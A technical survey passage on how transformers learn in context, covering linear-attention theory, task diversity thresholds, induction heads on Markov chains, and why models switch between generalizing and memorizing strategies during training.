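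Because each task appears in only one prompt, the $d^2$ could be a requirement on tasks or on prompts. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, separated the two by letting $k$ tasks recur across $n$ prompts. They worked out the error in the limit of many inputs, with the ratios $\kappa = k/d$ and $\tau = n/d^2$ held fixed. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but the formulas agree closely with simulations. For very long prompts, with $\kappa$ and $\tau$ both above 1, the layer's excess error on new tasks is

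$$\frac{\rho}{\tau - 1} \cdot \frac{\kappa}{\kappa - 1},$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance. Here the excess is the error beyond the noise itself.

For large $n$ the first factor is close to $\rho d^2/n$, which agrees with the earlier bound and shows that the number of prompts must grow quadratically with $d$. The second factor measures how much a limited list of tasks raises the excess error, and this effect shrinks quickly as tasks are added. With twice as many tasks as inputs, the excess error is double what it would be with unlimited tasks, and with ten times as many it is 11% higher. With 100 inputs, the layer therefore needs well over 10,000 prompts, but a few hundred distinct tasks are enough.

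So few tasks are enough because the layer can't store individual tasks. It can learn only how much their weight vectors vary in each direction, and estimating this takes a number of vectors proportional to $d$.

### Where the change is sharp

Lu and colleagues measured generalization by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has no gap, since it makes no use of the list. For linear attention, they let the prompts become very long and very numerous, with the ratio $c$ of $\tau$ to $\ell/d$ held fixed, where $\ell$ is the number of examples per prompt. The gap then becomes

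$$\begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1 \\[2mm] 0 & \kappa > 1. \end{cases}$$

With little noise, the gap is $1-\kappa$ when there are fewer tasks than input dimensions. Fifty random task vectors in 100 dimensions leave half of the directions uncovered, so the gap is half the variance of the noiseless outputs. At $\kappa = 1$ the tasks cover every direction, and the gap reaches zero.

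The gap falls linearly to zero and then stays there. Mathematically this is a phase transition, though only the slope changes suddenly, and only in the limit. With prompts of ordinary length or a limited number of prompts, the curve is smooth, and for large $\kappa$ the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$. The memorizing predictor's gap shrinks far more slowly, because closing it takes a number of tasks exponential in $d$.

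Lu and colleagues present their transition as a theoretical counterpart of the one in full transformers. Both thresholds grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but for 8 inputs, the theory puts the transition at 8 tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found it at more than 16,000. The thresholds probably differ because a full transformer can behave much like the memorizing predictor, as it did with up to 64 tasks. A single layer of linear attention cannot do this, since it can only specialize in the directions that its training tasks cover. The theory therefore explains how many tasks are enough to reveal the whole family, but not why a transformer that can memorize thousands of tasks eventually stops doing so.

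In their own experiments with a two-layer softmax transformer, Lu and colleagues found that the gap came close to zero even with fewer tasks than inputs. They suggest that a more powerful architecture may need fewer tasks. Their result is hard to compare with the 16,000, partly because their models trained repeatedly on at most 64,000 prompts instead of on 128 million different ones. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a small error, because a model that always predicts zero has almost no gap either.

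### Too few prompts

The formula for the excess error goes to infinity as $\tau$ falls to 1. At that point the number of training prompts equals the number of entries in the matrix, so the layer has just enough parameters to fit the noise exactly, as least squares did at its peak. Lu and colleagues found the same peak in softmax transformers, at a number of prompts roughly proportional to $d^2$. The peak comes from training to convergence on a fixed set of prompts, and they don't expect it in models that see new data at every step, as most language models do.

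In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) worked out what happens during training in this situation for a layer of finite size. The prediction depends linearly on the layer's combined weights, so the equations for gradient descent have an exact solution. The weights' component along each direction approaches its final value independently, and faster where the loss curves more steeply.

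They compared training on 10 prompts with training on 100, using a different task for each prompt. Each task had 10 inputs, and each prompt had 100 examples. With 10 prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 prompts, the loss on new tasks fell steadily throughout training. In a simplified version of the layer with 100 weights, 10 prompts leave 90 directions in which changing the weights does not change the training loss, so the data have no influence on the weights in those directions.

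Bai and Huang call the two outcomes memorization and generalization. The gap between training and test loss drops steeply as prompts are added, though they point out that this is not strictly a phase transition, because all the sizes are finite. In their set-up, every new prompt also brings a new task, so what they call task diversity is also the amount of data. The layer has 110 weights, so it can fit 10 prompts almost exactly, whatever tasks they contain. What they call memorization is therefore closer to ordinary overfitting than to the behavior of the memorizing predictor, which recognizes a known task even in a new prompt.

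### Which tasks, as well as how many

All these results assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues extended the theory of linear attention to cases where the two distributions differ in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025). They let the weight vectors vary more in some directions than in others, and differently in training and testing. The error then splits into one part that depends on how much the test tasks vary overall and another that depends on how well their directions match those of the training tasks. The second part is largest for test tasks that lie in directions where the training tasks barely varied.

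If the training tasks vary in only $r$ of the $d$ directions, the transition in the isotropic theory still occurs, but at $r$ training tasks instead of $d$, whatever the test tasks are. Even with unlimited data and unlimited training tasks of this kind, an error remains in proportion to the part of the test tasks that lies outside those $r$ directions. This fits the earlier finding that transformers trained on weight vectors from a subspace fail on weight vectors outside it.

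More training tasks can increase the error. In calculations by Letey and colleagues, this happened when the test tasks lay in the directions least common in training. A likely reason is that the layer learns to rely on its estimates in the common directions. When a test task has no component in those directions, these estimates are only noise from the short prompt, and more of that noise reaches the predictions of a layer trained on more tasks.

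To see whether this carries over to softmax attention, they trained a two-layer transformer on functions of 20 inputs and tested it on many different task distributions. Their measure of mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the resulting errors. A much simpler measure, which only compares the variances of training and test tasks in each direction, reached 0.96. So the main conclusion, that the match between training and test tasks matters, doesn't depend on the exact formula.

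When only a few training tasks are available, the theory gives a lower error on new tasks if the training tasks are somewhat more concentrated in the most important directions than the test tasks are. The layer then learns those directions well instead of learning all directions badly. Too much concentration is harmful, and the advantage fades once there are enough tasks to cover the weaker directions.

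## How do transformers learn Markov chains from context?

Each token in text comes from a fixed vocabulary and is both a target to predict and evidence for predicting later tokens, whereas a regression prompt separates inputs from outputs. Markov chains are among the simplest synthetic data with the same structure as text. Each sequence has its own transition matrix, a table of next-state probabilities, which the model must infer from the sequence so far.

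Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that Markov chains also resemble language in that even a model that knew the transition matrix exactly could not be sure of the next state. A noiseless linear function, by contrast, has one right answer for each input.

### Counting states or counting transitions

A crude way to estimate the probability that B follows the sequence A B A A B A is to count states and ignore their order. B accounts for two of the six states, and adding one to each state's count gives B a probability of $(2+1)/(6+2) = 3/8$. A better method counts only the states that followed A earlier, because the current state is A. B followed A twice and A followed A once, so adding one to each count gives B a probability of $(2+1)/(3+2) = 3/5$.

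In general, if $n_{ij}$ is the number of times state $j$ has followed state $i$, $n_i$ is the total number of transitions out of $i$, and there are $C$ states, the estimate is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + C}.$$

When every possible row of the matrix is equally likely in advance, this is almost exactly the generalizing predictor, as ridge regression was for linear functions. Researchers call the single-state counts unigram statistics and the transition counts bigram statistics.

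### How an induction head counts

An induction head is a pair of attention steps in successive layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that state into its own residual stream. In the second layer, the last position looks for positions where the copied state matches its own state, and reads which states those positions hold. For the example, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
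|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Previous state, copied by layer 1 | none | A | B | A | A | B |
| Attention from position 6 in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The three matching positions hold B, A and B, so their average gives B a probability of 2/3. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it averages over all the matches instead of copying from one. The first layer has to copy information about the previous token into each position before the matching can happen, because the B at position 2 initially contains no information about the A before it. In their experiments, one-layer transformers never reached the right solution.

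The average is a raw frequency, 2/3, instead of the add-one estimate, 3/5. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that a transformer can add the smoothing with a start token, a fixed marker that many models place before every sequence. Suppose the last position gives 2/5 of its attention to the start token and 1/5 to each of the three matches, and the start token counts equally for A and B. The start token then adds 1/5 to the probability of B, and the two matches followed by B add 2/5, so the total is $1/5 + 2/5 = 3/5$, the same as with add-one smoothing.

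### Why the induction head appears suddenly

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks on Markov chains of two or three states, with a new transition matrix for every sequence. At first, the models gave every state the same probability. They soon learned to base predictions on counts of single states, improved little for a long time, and then abruptly switched to counts of transitions, which made their predictions nearly optimal. By the end of training, their attention followed the same two steps as the construction above.

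The researchers changed the training data to test whether learning to count states helps transformers learn to count transitions. If a two-state chain is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, both states are equally common in the long run, so counting them doesn't help predict the next one. Transformers trained on data where state counts were uninformative learned to count transitions much faster, even when tested on the original data. Learning to count states therefore seems to delay learning to count transitions, which is the better method.

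An analysis of a simplified model suggests why. The second layer starts learning to match states from the first training step, but the first layer gets a useful signal only after the second has made some progress. Until then, the first layer mostly learns to look at the current position, which favours single-state counting. It later tends to look three or five positions back as well as one, although only looking one position back helps. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in the full transformers.

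Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain the sudden drop with a model in which only two numbers matter. The first layer attends to the previous state with strength $\delta$, and the second layer attends to matches with strength $\beta$. Neither layer's attention helps without the other's, because the second layer finds matches by reading the first layer's copy of the previous state. To a first approximation, the benefit is therefore proportional to the product $\beta\delta$, whose gradient is zero when both numbers are zero.

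Two slight regularities in the data get training off this flat region. A random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which pushes $\delta$ up. And states that often follow the current one tend to have slightly more of it in their past, which pushes $\beta$ up. For sequences of length $N$, the two numbers at first grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{a\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{b}{3N},$$

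where $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ is roughly $\log N$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. With ten states, $b$ is only about 0.08. Once both numbers are near one, the softmax quickly sharpens the attention and the loss plunges. A steady build-up can thus produce an abrupt improvement. The matching in the second layer grows faster, in agreement with Edelman's analysis.

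To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removes the regularity behind $\delta$. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts that an induction head forms in time proportional to $N/\log N$ when the model is trained only on its final prediction. This prediction held in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward network, but the theory does not cover more sophisticated optimizers or position encodings.

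*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives a much steeper increase, with the square of the context length, for a task where the model must find the label of one item in a list. One likely reason is that only one pair in the list is relevant, whereas a long Markov sequence contains many transitions out of the current state.

### Memorizing chains instead

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew their training sequences from a fixed list of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states. As with a fixed list of regression tasks, a two-layer transformer could either identify the chain behind a sequence and use the matrix it had memorized for that chain, or estimate the next-state probabilities from the context alone. It could do either using state counts or transition counts, which gives four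 possible strategies.

Suppose the list has two chains. The first moves from A to B with probability 0.4 and from B to A with probability 0.8. For the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Both spend two thirds of their time in A, so state counts cannot tell them apart, but the transitions in A B A A B A make the first chain about 170 times as likely. The four strategies then give these predictions:

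| Strategy | Name in Park and colleagues | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the chain from its states | unigram retrieval | 0.25 |
| Identify the chain from its transitions | bigram retrieval | 0.40 |
| Count states | unigram inference | 0.375 |
| Count transitions | bigram inference | 0.60 |

(The last two rows use add-one smoothing. Park and colleagues leave it out when counting states, which would give 1/3.)

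They used two tests to tell which strategy a model follows. Shuffling a sequence preserves its state counts but destroys its transitions, so it should change a model's predictions only if the model uses transitions. To detect memorization, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and worked out the transition matrix implied by its predictions. If the model relies on memorized chains, this matrix should be closer to the matrices in the training list than to those in an equally long list of random matrices.

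Transformers trained on few chains memorized them. Those trained on many chains instead made predictions by counting how often each state appeared in the context, and with enough training they used the transitions between states. Among models trained for the same number of steps, error on new chains fell abruptly when the number of training chains reached about 64. A model trained on 128 chains learned to handle new chains after about 600 steps, but its error on them later rose as it returned to memorization, an effect called transient generalization.

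Park and colleagues reproduced a model's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four strategies. They fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, yet these weights also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. That error falls while transition counting is the best strategy the model has learned. It rises again as the model slowly shifts to identifying a training chain from its transitions, which gives a lower training loss. The close fit describes the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the network contains a separate mechanism for each strategy.

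The number of chains needed also depends on the model and the data. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before transition counting appeared. Park and colleagues suggest that memorization develops faster in a larger model. With only two states per chain, even 2,048 chains were too few, because such small transition matrices are easy to memorize. When each token encoded a whole transition instead of a state, the model no longer went through a stage of identifying chains from their states.

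Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on chains with 30 states, using up to 10,000 transition matrices. Models with activation vectors of length 32 or less neither memorized nor generalized when there were many matrices, while larger models memorized short lists of matrices and generalized from long ones. But a model trained on only one matrix, with its states randomly relabelled for every sequence, did about as well on new chains as a model that saw a new matrix every time. Relabelling provided enough variety from a single chain, as there are about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to relabel 30 states. Counting transitions was evidently easier to learn than storing the one matrix and inferring the labels, which a model could in principle have done.

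Relabelling still uses a fixed set of 30 symbols. Lepage and colleagues also tried giving the states new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model could not attach a fixed meaning to them. The model could then handle chains with more than twice as many states as in training, only slightly less accurately than direct counting. A model with ordinary learned embeddings cannot represent the extra states, and it also did worse on chains with fewer states. Random embeddings also made the model more robust when the transition probabilities were more evenly spread than in training. But the model with random embeddings needed four layers instead of two and was slightly less accurate on chains like those in training.

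### The circuits behind the four strategies

Gibson and colleagues looked for the mechanisms behind Park's four strategies in two-layer transformers with feed-forward networks, again using ten states. They treated the network as a graph of connections between its parts, replaced the vector passing along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different sparse circuit for each strategy.

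When the model counts states, its first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first feed-forward network turns the frequencies into a prediction. To identify a chain from its states, the model computes the same average, combines it with the current state, and uses both feed-forward networks to retrieve the memorized probabilities. When it counts transitions, it uses an induction head, and much of the information passes through the first feed-forward network.

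Identifying a chain from its transitions involves a circuit that nobody had traced before. It also begins by copying the previous state, but then does something quite different. The first feed-forward network encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors instead of looking for matches, and the second feed-forward network decodes the average together with the current state:

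$$\varphi_n = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

Here $\hat\pi_n$ is the predicted distribution over the next state. The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, an activation that encodes which task the prompt shows. Gibson and colleagues call the circuit a task recognition head.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. A linear code for a pair would add a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, and the average would not show which states occurred together. The sequences A B A A B A and A A A B B A would have the same average, although only the second contains a transition from B to B.

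To check that the model uses the task vector, the researchers took the vector computed from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain. The model's predictions switched to the first chain's transition probabilities. The earlier probing experiments on linear regression did not include this kind of intervention. During training, the task vectors also separated into clusters, one for each chain. Linear probes suggest that the vectors encode how probable each memorized chain is, not the transition counts.

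### A race between two circuits

All of Gibson's models started by counting states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to identify the chain from its states and later gradually began to use transitions, while those trained on more chains abruptly formed an induction head. At 94 chains, some models formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, even though the models differed only in their random starting weights.

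Gibson and colleagues explain this boundary as a race. Suppose a model mixes the predictions of two developing circuits:

$$\hat\pi = \theta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\theta$ if circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does. But $\theta$ also scales the gradient that reaches circuit $a$, so the circuit that is ahead learns faster and the other gets little training. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model ends up using, even if the other would eventually have been better. Memorization takes longer with more chains, but the time an induction head needs to form hardly depends on their number, so past a certain number of chains the model ends up using the induction head.

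Two interventions support this account. When the researchers slowed the induction head's learning by reducing the gradient on its copying step, the boundary roughly doubled. When they helped memorization by giving the second feed-forward network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the boundary rose tenfold. The first result is particularly informative because the intervention changed only the speed of learning, not what the network could compute.

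### A limit on how many chains fit

With about 94 to 7,000 chains, the model forms the induction head first but eventually switches to the task recognition head, because memorizing gives a lower training loss. Above 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect the model to keep the induction head indefinitely.

They could not observe this upper boundary directly, because a model that has not yet switched might still do so with more training. Instead, they measured how long the induction head lasted with different numbers of chains. This time increased ever more steeply, roughly as $1/(K^*-K)^2$ for $K$ chains, with a best fit of $K^* \approx 7{,}000$. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains that a model memorizes, put the limit at about 5,000. The estimates are reasonably close, but both extrapolate beyond the measurements.

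The limit seems to come from the difficulty of decoding the task vector. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains it could usefully memorize by a factor of ten, while adding one to the encoder made little difference. The number of chains also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100, which is the number of entries in a ten-state transition matrix.

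With a task vector at least that long and enough training chains, the same stripped-down circuit learned to handle new chains. It stored the transition statistics in the vector and used them to make its predictions, without an induction head. So averaging the evidence into a task vector is not inherently memorization. With few training chains, the circuit memorized them even when the vector could hold the whole transition matrix.

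Separating the race from the storage limit helps to reconcile the thresholds found in other experiments. Park's abrupt improvement at about 64 chains resembles the outcome of the race. In regression, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold where extra training began to favour generalization over memorization, and this threshold is closer to the storage limit. That would also fit their finding that enlarging a small model raised its threshold.

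### Chains with a longer memory

In a chain of order $k$, the next state depends on the last $k$ states. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on chains of order 2. The models went through similar stages, counting single states, then pairs, then triples. Models with one head per layer never learned to count triples.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can nevertheless count transitions for chains of any order $k$, provided it also has feed-forward networks and layer normalization, which Edelman's models lacked. Earlier constructions needed either $k$ heads in the first layer or a third layer. The new construction packs several states into one vector by giving them weights of 1, 3, 9 and so on, with larger weights for older states. The context "B A" then becomes one part A and three parts B, and "A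 B" becomes the reverse. No two contexts produce the same mixture, so the second layer can find exact matches by comparing these vectors. The proof that training finds such a solution covers only a simplified model and chains of order 1.

However, exact matches soon become rare. Ten states and order 3 give 1,000 possible contexts, many of which appear once or never in a sequence of a few hundred states. In A B A A B A, the last two states, "B A", have occurred together only once before, followed by A, so counting alone would give B a probability of zero as the next state.

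D'Angelo and colleagues show that an induction head can avoid this by also giving some weight to partial matches. Suppose each matching state in the context multiplies the attention by four. The exact match then has weight 16, which counts toward A. The context "A A", which shares only its most recent state with "B A", has weight 4, which counts toward B. Two contexts with no match have weight 1 each, and both count toward A. The probability of B becomes $4/22$, or about 18%. Classical language models based on word counts use a similar method, called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing. As the attention weights get larger, exact matches dominate, and the head approaches pure counting.

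If every context has its own unrelated probabilities, what follows "A A" gives no information about what follows "B A", so partial matches don't help and the best method is to add a constant to the exact counts. On such data, trained transformers with a start token matched the best possible predictor. When contexts with the same recent states had similar probabilities, the models combined the start token with partial matching. Without a start token, they used partial matching alone.

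### Working out which earlier states matter

In the tasks so far, the next state has always depended on the most recent states. In language, the word that matters most for a prediction may be several words back, and its distance changes from sentence to sentence. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) models this with Markov chains in which the next state depends on a single earlier state, a number of steps back called the lag. The lag varied between sequences while the transition matrix stayed the same, so a model could store the matrix in its weights.

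Transformers without feed-forward networks needed at least three layers for this task. The researchers compared the trained models with a three-layer construction. Its first layer calculates how well each possible lag explains each state, the second combines this evidence over the sequence, and the third attends to the state at the best lag. The trained models' attention patterns looked much the same. This method needs far less data than treating the sequence as a general high-order chain, which requires estimating separate probabilities for every possible context.

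D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied sequences in which the lag can change at every step. Each sequence has its own hidden weights, which give the probability of each lag. D'Angelo and Flammarion argue that language models may face a similar problem. A model can't store statistics for every long phrase, but it can learn which words tend to follow which, and then use the context to judge which earlier words matter.

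Estimating the hidden weights calls for a variation on gradient descent, because they have to be positive and sum to one, and an ordinary gradient step can break both rules. Mirror descent multiplies each weight by a positive factor and then rescales them all. Starting from equal weights for $m$ lags, one step gives

$$\hat\lambda_g = \frac{\exp\!\big(\eta\, m \sum_t \gamma_t(g)\big)}{\sum_h \exp\!\big(\eta\, m \sum_t \gamma_t(h)\big)},$$

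where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma_t(g)$ is the probability that lag $g$ produced the state at position $t$, if all lags were equally likely beforehand.

Suppose the next state copies the selected earlier one with probability 0.8, and the possible lags are 1 and 2. In A B A A B A, the third state is A. Lag 1 points to B and lag 2 to A, so if both lags were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities that they were selected are 0.2 and 0.8. Summed over the last four states, these probabilities are 1.7 for lag 1 and 2.3 for lag 2. With a step size of 1/3, the estimated weights are 0.40 and 0.60. The exact Bayesian averages under a uniform prior are 0.41 and 0.59. The last state is A and the one before it is B, so the estimated probability that B comes next is $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.56$.

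A three-layer transformer can carry out this step exactly. The attention weights in its first layer are the values $\gamma_t(g)$, the second layer averages them, and the softmax in the third turns the averages into the estimated weights. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that, with the right step size, the result agrees with the Bayesian average to a first approximation when the sequence contains little evidence. Trained three-layer models closely matched the construction in their predictions and attention patterns.

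One step of mirror descent becomes less accurate on longer sequences, but a few more steps bring the estimate much closer to the Bayesian average. Deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps. Running mirror descent until the weights stop changing would give the weights that best fit the sequence, but those weights predict less well than the Bayesian average.

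## Why do models generalize when memorizing would fit better, and why can the ability fade?

When a model trains on a fixed list of tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Although training is designed only to reduce that loss, transformers often come close to the generalizing predictor first, and so do well on new tasks. Some later move away from it and lose this ability.

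### An ability that fades while the training loss falls

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied how in-context learning fades in a classification task. They trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each prompt held eight labelled images and a query image to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the model could find a match and copy its label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorize the label for each of the 1,600 characters and ignore the examples.

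The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In one, they randomly relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1, so memorized labels were useless. In the other, no example showed the query's character, so the model could not answer by copying.

An earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 training steps, before copying reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained most of their models for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the relabelled prompts peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the test of memorized labels slowly rose. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the change.

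Copying a label already gives the right answer to every training prompt, so it isn't obvious why more training should replace copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that the cause is the softmax, which always leaves some attention on the wrong examples. A copied answer therefore never gets quite all of the probability, and the loss penalizes that shortfall even when the answer is right.

Deeper models lost the ability about as fast as shallower ones. More classes raised its peak and slowed its decline. When some classes were moderately more common than others, copying peaked much later and declined slowly, but when a few classes dominated the data, it never appeared. Wider activation vectors also slowed the decline. They gave no consistent benefit on data that only copying could solve, so the researchers infer that extra width reduces competition between the two strategies for space in the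 residual stream.

The most effective remedy was an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. At moderate strengths, copying no longer faded within the training times tested, and the memorized labels faded instead. When the penalty was too strong, copying faded again, but memorization did not replace it. The results suggest that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing. Penalizing only the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also reduced the fading, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. This fits other evidence that transformers store memorized facts mainly in their feed-forward layers.

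### Two strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, to study what replaces copying. Each prompt had two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes.

At the end of training, the model still depended on the prompt. When the correct label was missing, its accuracy was barely above chance. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the model picked it over the other label 98.7% of the time. It had memorized enough about each character to choose between two candidate labels, but it took the candidates from the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

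The model had copied labels using an induction head, which found the image that matched the query and read the label after it. As copying faded, the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position and attended to their own instead. The second layer hardly changed. Putting the final second layer into versions of the model saved earlier in training barely changed their behavior, except in versions saved during the initial plateau.

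This shared layer helps explain why copying appears. The model learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, where every prompt had new random labels. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a normal run. A second layer from a model trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked if they took it from the middle of training, but copying never appeared if they took it after the hybrid strategy had fully formed. Gibson's experiments on Markov chains had shown circuits competing to form first, and here the slower strategy also helped the faster one form.

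The researchers reproduced this pattern in a simplified model of the training loss:

$$\mathcal L = (\ell_{\text{copy}} + \mu)\,\ell_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\,c.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{copy}}$ and $\ell_{\text{hybrid}}$ are the errors of the two strategies, and both depend on the same second-layer parameters. The term $c$ penalizes having both strategies in the first layer, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Copying forms first because its part of the first layer has only 20 numbers to learn, versus 160 for the hybrid. The constant $\mu$ is the small error that remains when copying works as well as it can. If $\mu$ is positive, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually takes over.

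If $\mu$ were zero, copying should last. The researchers tested this by making the matching example in the training prompts identical to the query image, which makes the match easier. Normally it was a different drawing of the same character. With identical images, copying persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model. This supports the idea that copying fades because its matches are imperfect.

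### Weighing loss against complexity

Transient generalization also occurs in a one-layer transformer that never forms an induction head. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, therefore looked for an explanation that doesn't depend on particular circuits. They used rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best solution to a problem under limited resources. They trained transformers in three settings, each with a fixed list of tasks:

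| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | the proportions of ball types in one urn | infers which training urns could have produced the draws | counts each type in the prompt and adds one |
| Regression | one weight vector | averages the training vectors, weighted by how well they fit | ridge regression |
| Classification | one item with a label of 0 or 1 | compares the query with the training items | compares the query with the items in the prompt |

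In all three settings, the transformers' behaviour moved between the two predictors. They memorized almost at once when trained on few tasks and generalized for the whole run when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and memorized later.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a transformer's prediction $h$ as a weighted average of the memorizing prediction $M$ and the generalizing prediction $G$:

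$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\big).$$

The weight $p$ is the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign to the memorizing predictor after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, and $\eta$ is the corresponding log odds. The first term of $\eta$ is the evidence for memorizing, which depends on $\Delta L$, the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The second term is the prior, which favours simpler predictors.

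$K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. The true measure is the length of the shortest program that computes each one, but nobody can calculate that in general. The researchers instead compressed each predictor's code and the data it stores with four standard compression programs, then used the smallest compressed size. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so $K_M$ grows with $D$, while $K_G$ stays the same.

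The researchers fitted three parameters to the transformers' outputs:

- $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional training brings diminishing returns. An ideal Bayesian learner would have $\alpha = 0$, and its evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it takes four times as much training to double the evidence.
- $\beta$ converts compressed size into a cost for the transformer. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker preference for simple predictors.
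- $\gamma$ sets how much evidence each unit of training provides.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.05$ and the complexity term is 10. (These are made-up values.) In the earlier example with two training tasks, the memorizing predictor gave 7.5 for an input of 3, and ridge regression gave 5.76. The transformer's prediction would then change as follows:

| Training steps | Evidence | $\eta$ | Weight on memorizing | Prediction |
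|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.77 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 6.63 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% | 7.49 |

Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates even though it fits the training data less well. The evidence for memorizing keeps growing and eventually outweighs the complexity penalty, which stays fixed.

On this account, the generalizing predictor can be the Bayesian choice even though it isn't optimal for the training tasks, because there is a prior over predictors as well as over tasks. Raventós and colleagues called such behaviour non-Bayesian, but they considered only a prior over tasks.

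### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of training time and task number and held back the rest as a check. They repeated this for 72 configurations with different prompt lengths, numbers of inputs or ball types, and feed-forward widths. Each covered 11 training runs, with 4 to 4,096 tasks. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. For classification, its agreement with the transformers' answers averaged 0.92, and for urns, the rank correlation averaged 0.97. Park's earlier weighted average for Markov chains needed separate weights for every combination of training time and task number, which would require more than 900 parameters for many of these configurations.

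The fit is impressive for a formula with three parameters, but the formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, when the model has learned neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested its predictions only on sequences from the training tasks. In three classification configurations, the formula fitted well only after they multiplied the compressed code size of the generalizing predictor by five, so compressed size is evidently an imperfect measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn.

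Wider feed-forward layers led to more memorization, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with their width. In the image experiments, wider activation vectors had slowed the fading. Both results make sense if feed-forward layers store memorized tasks, while both strategies need space in the residual stream.

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the training time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

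$$N^*(D) = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

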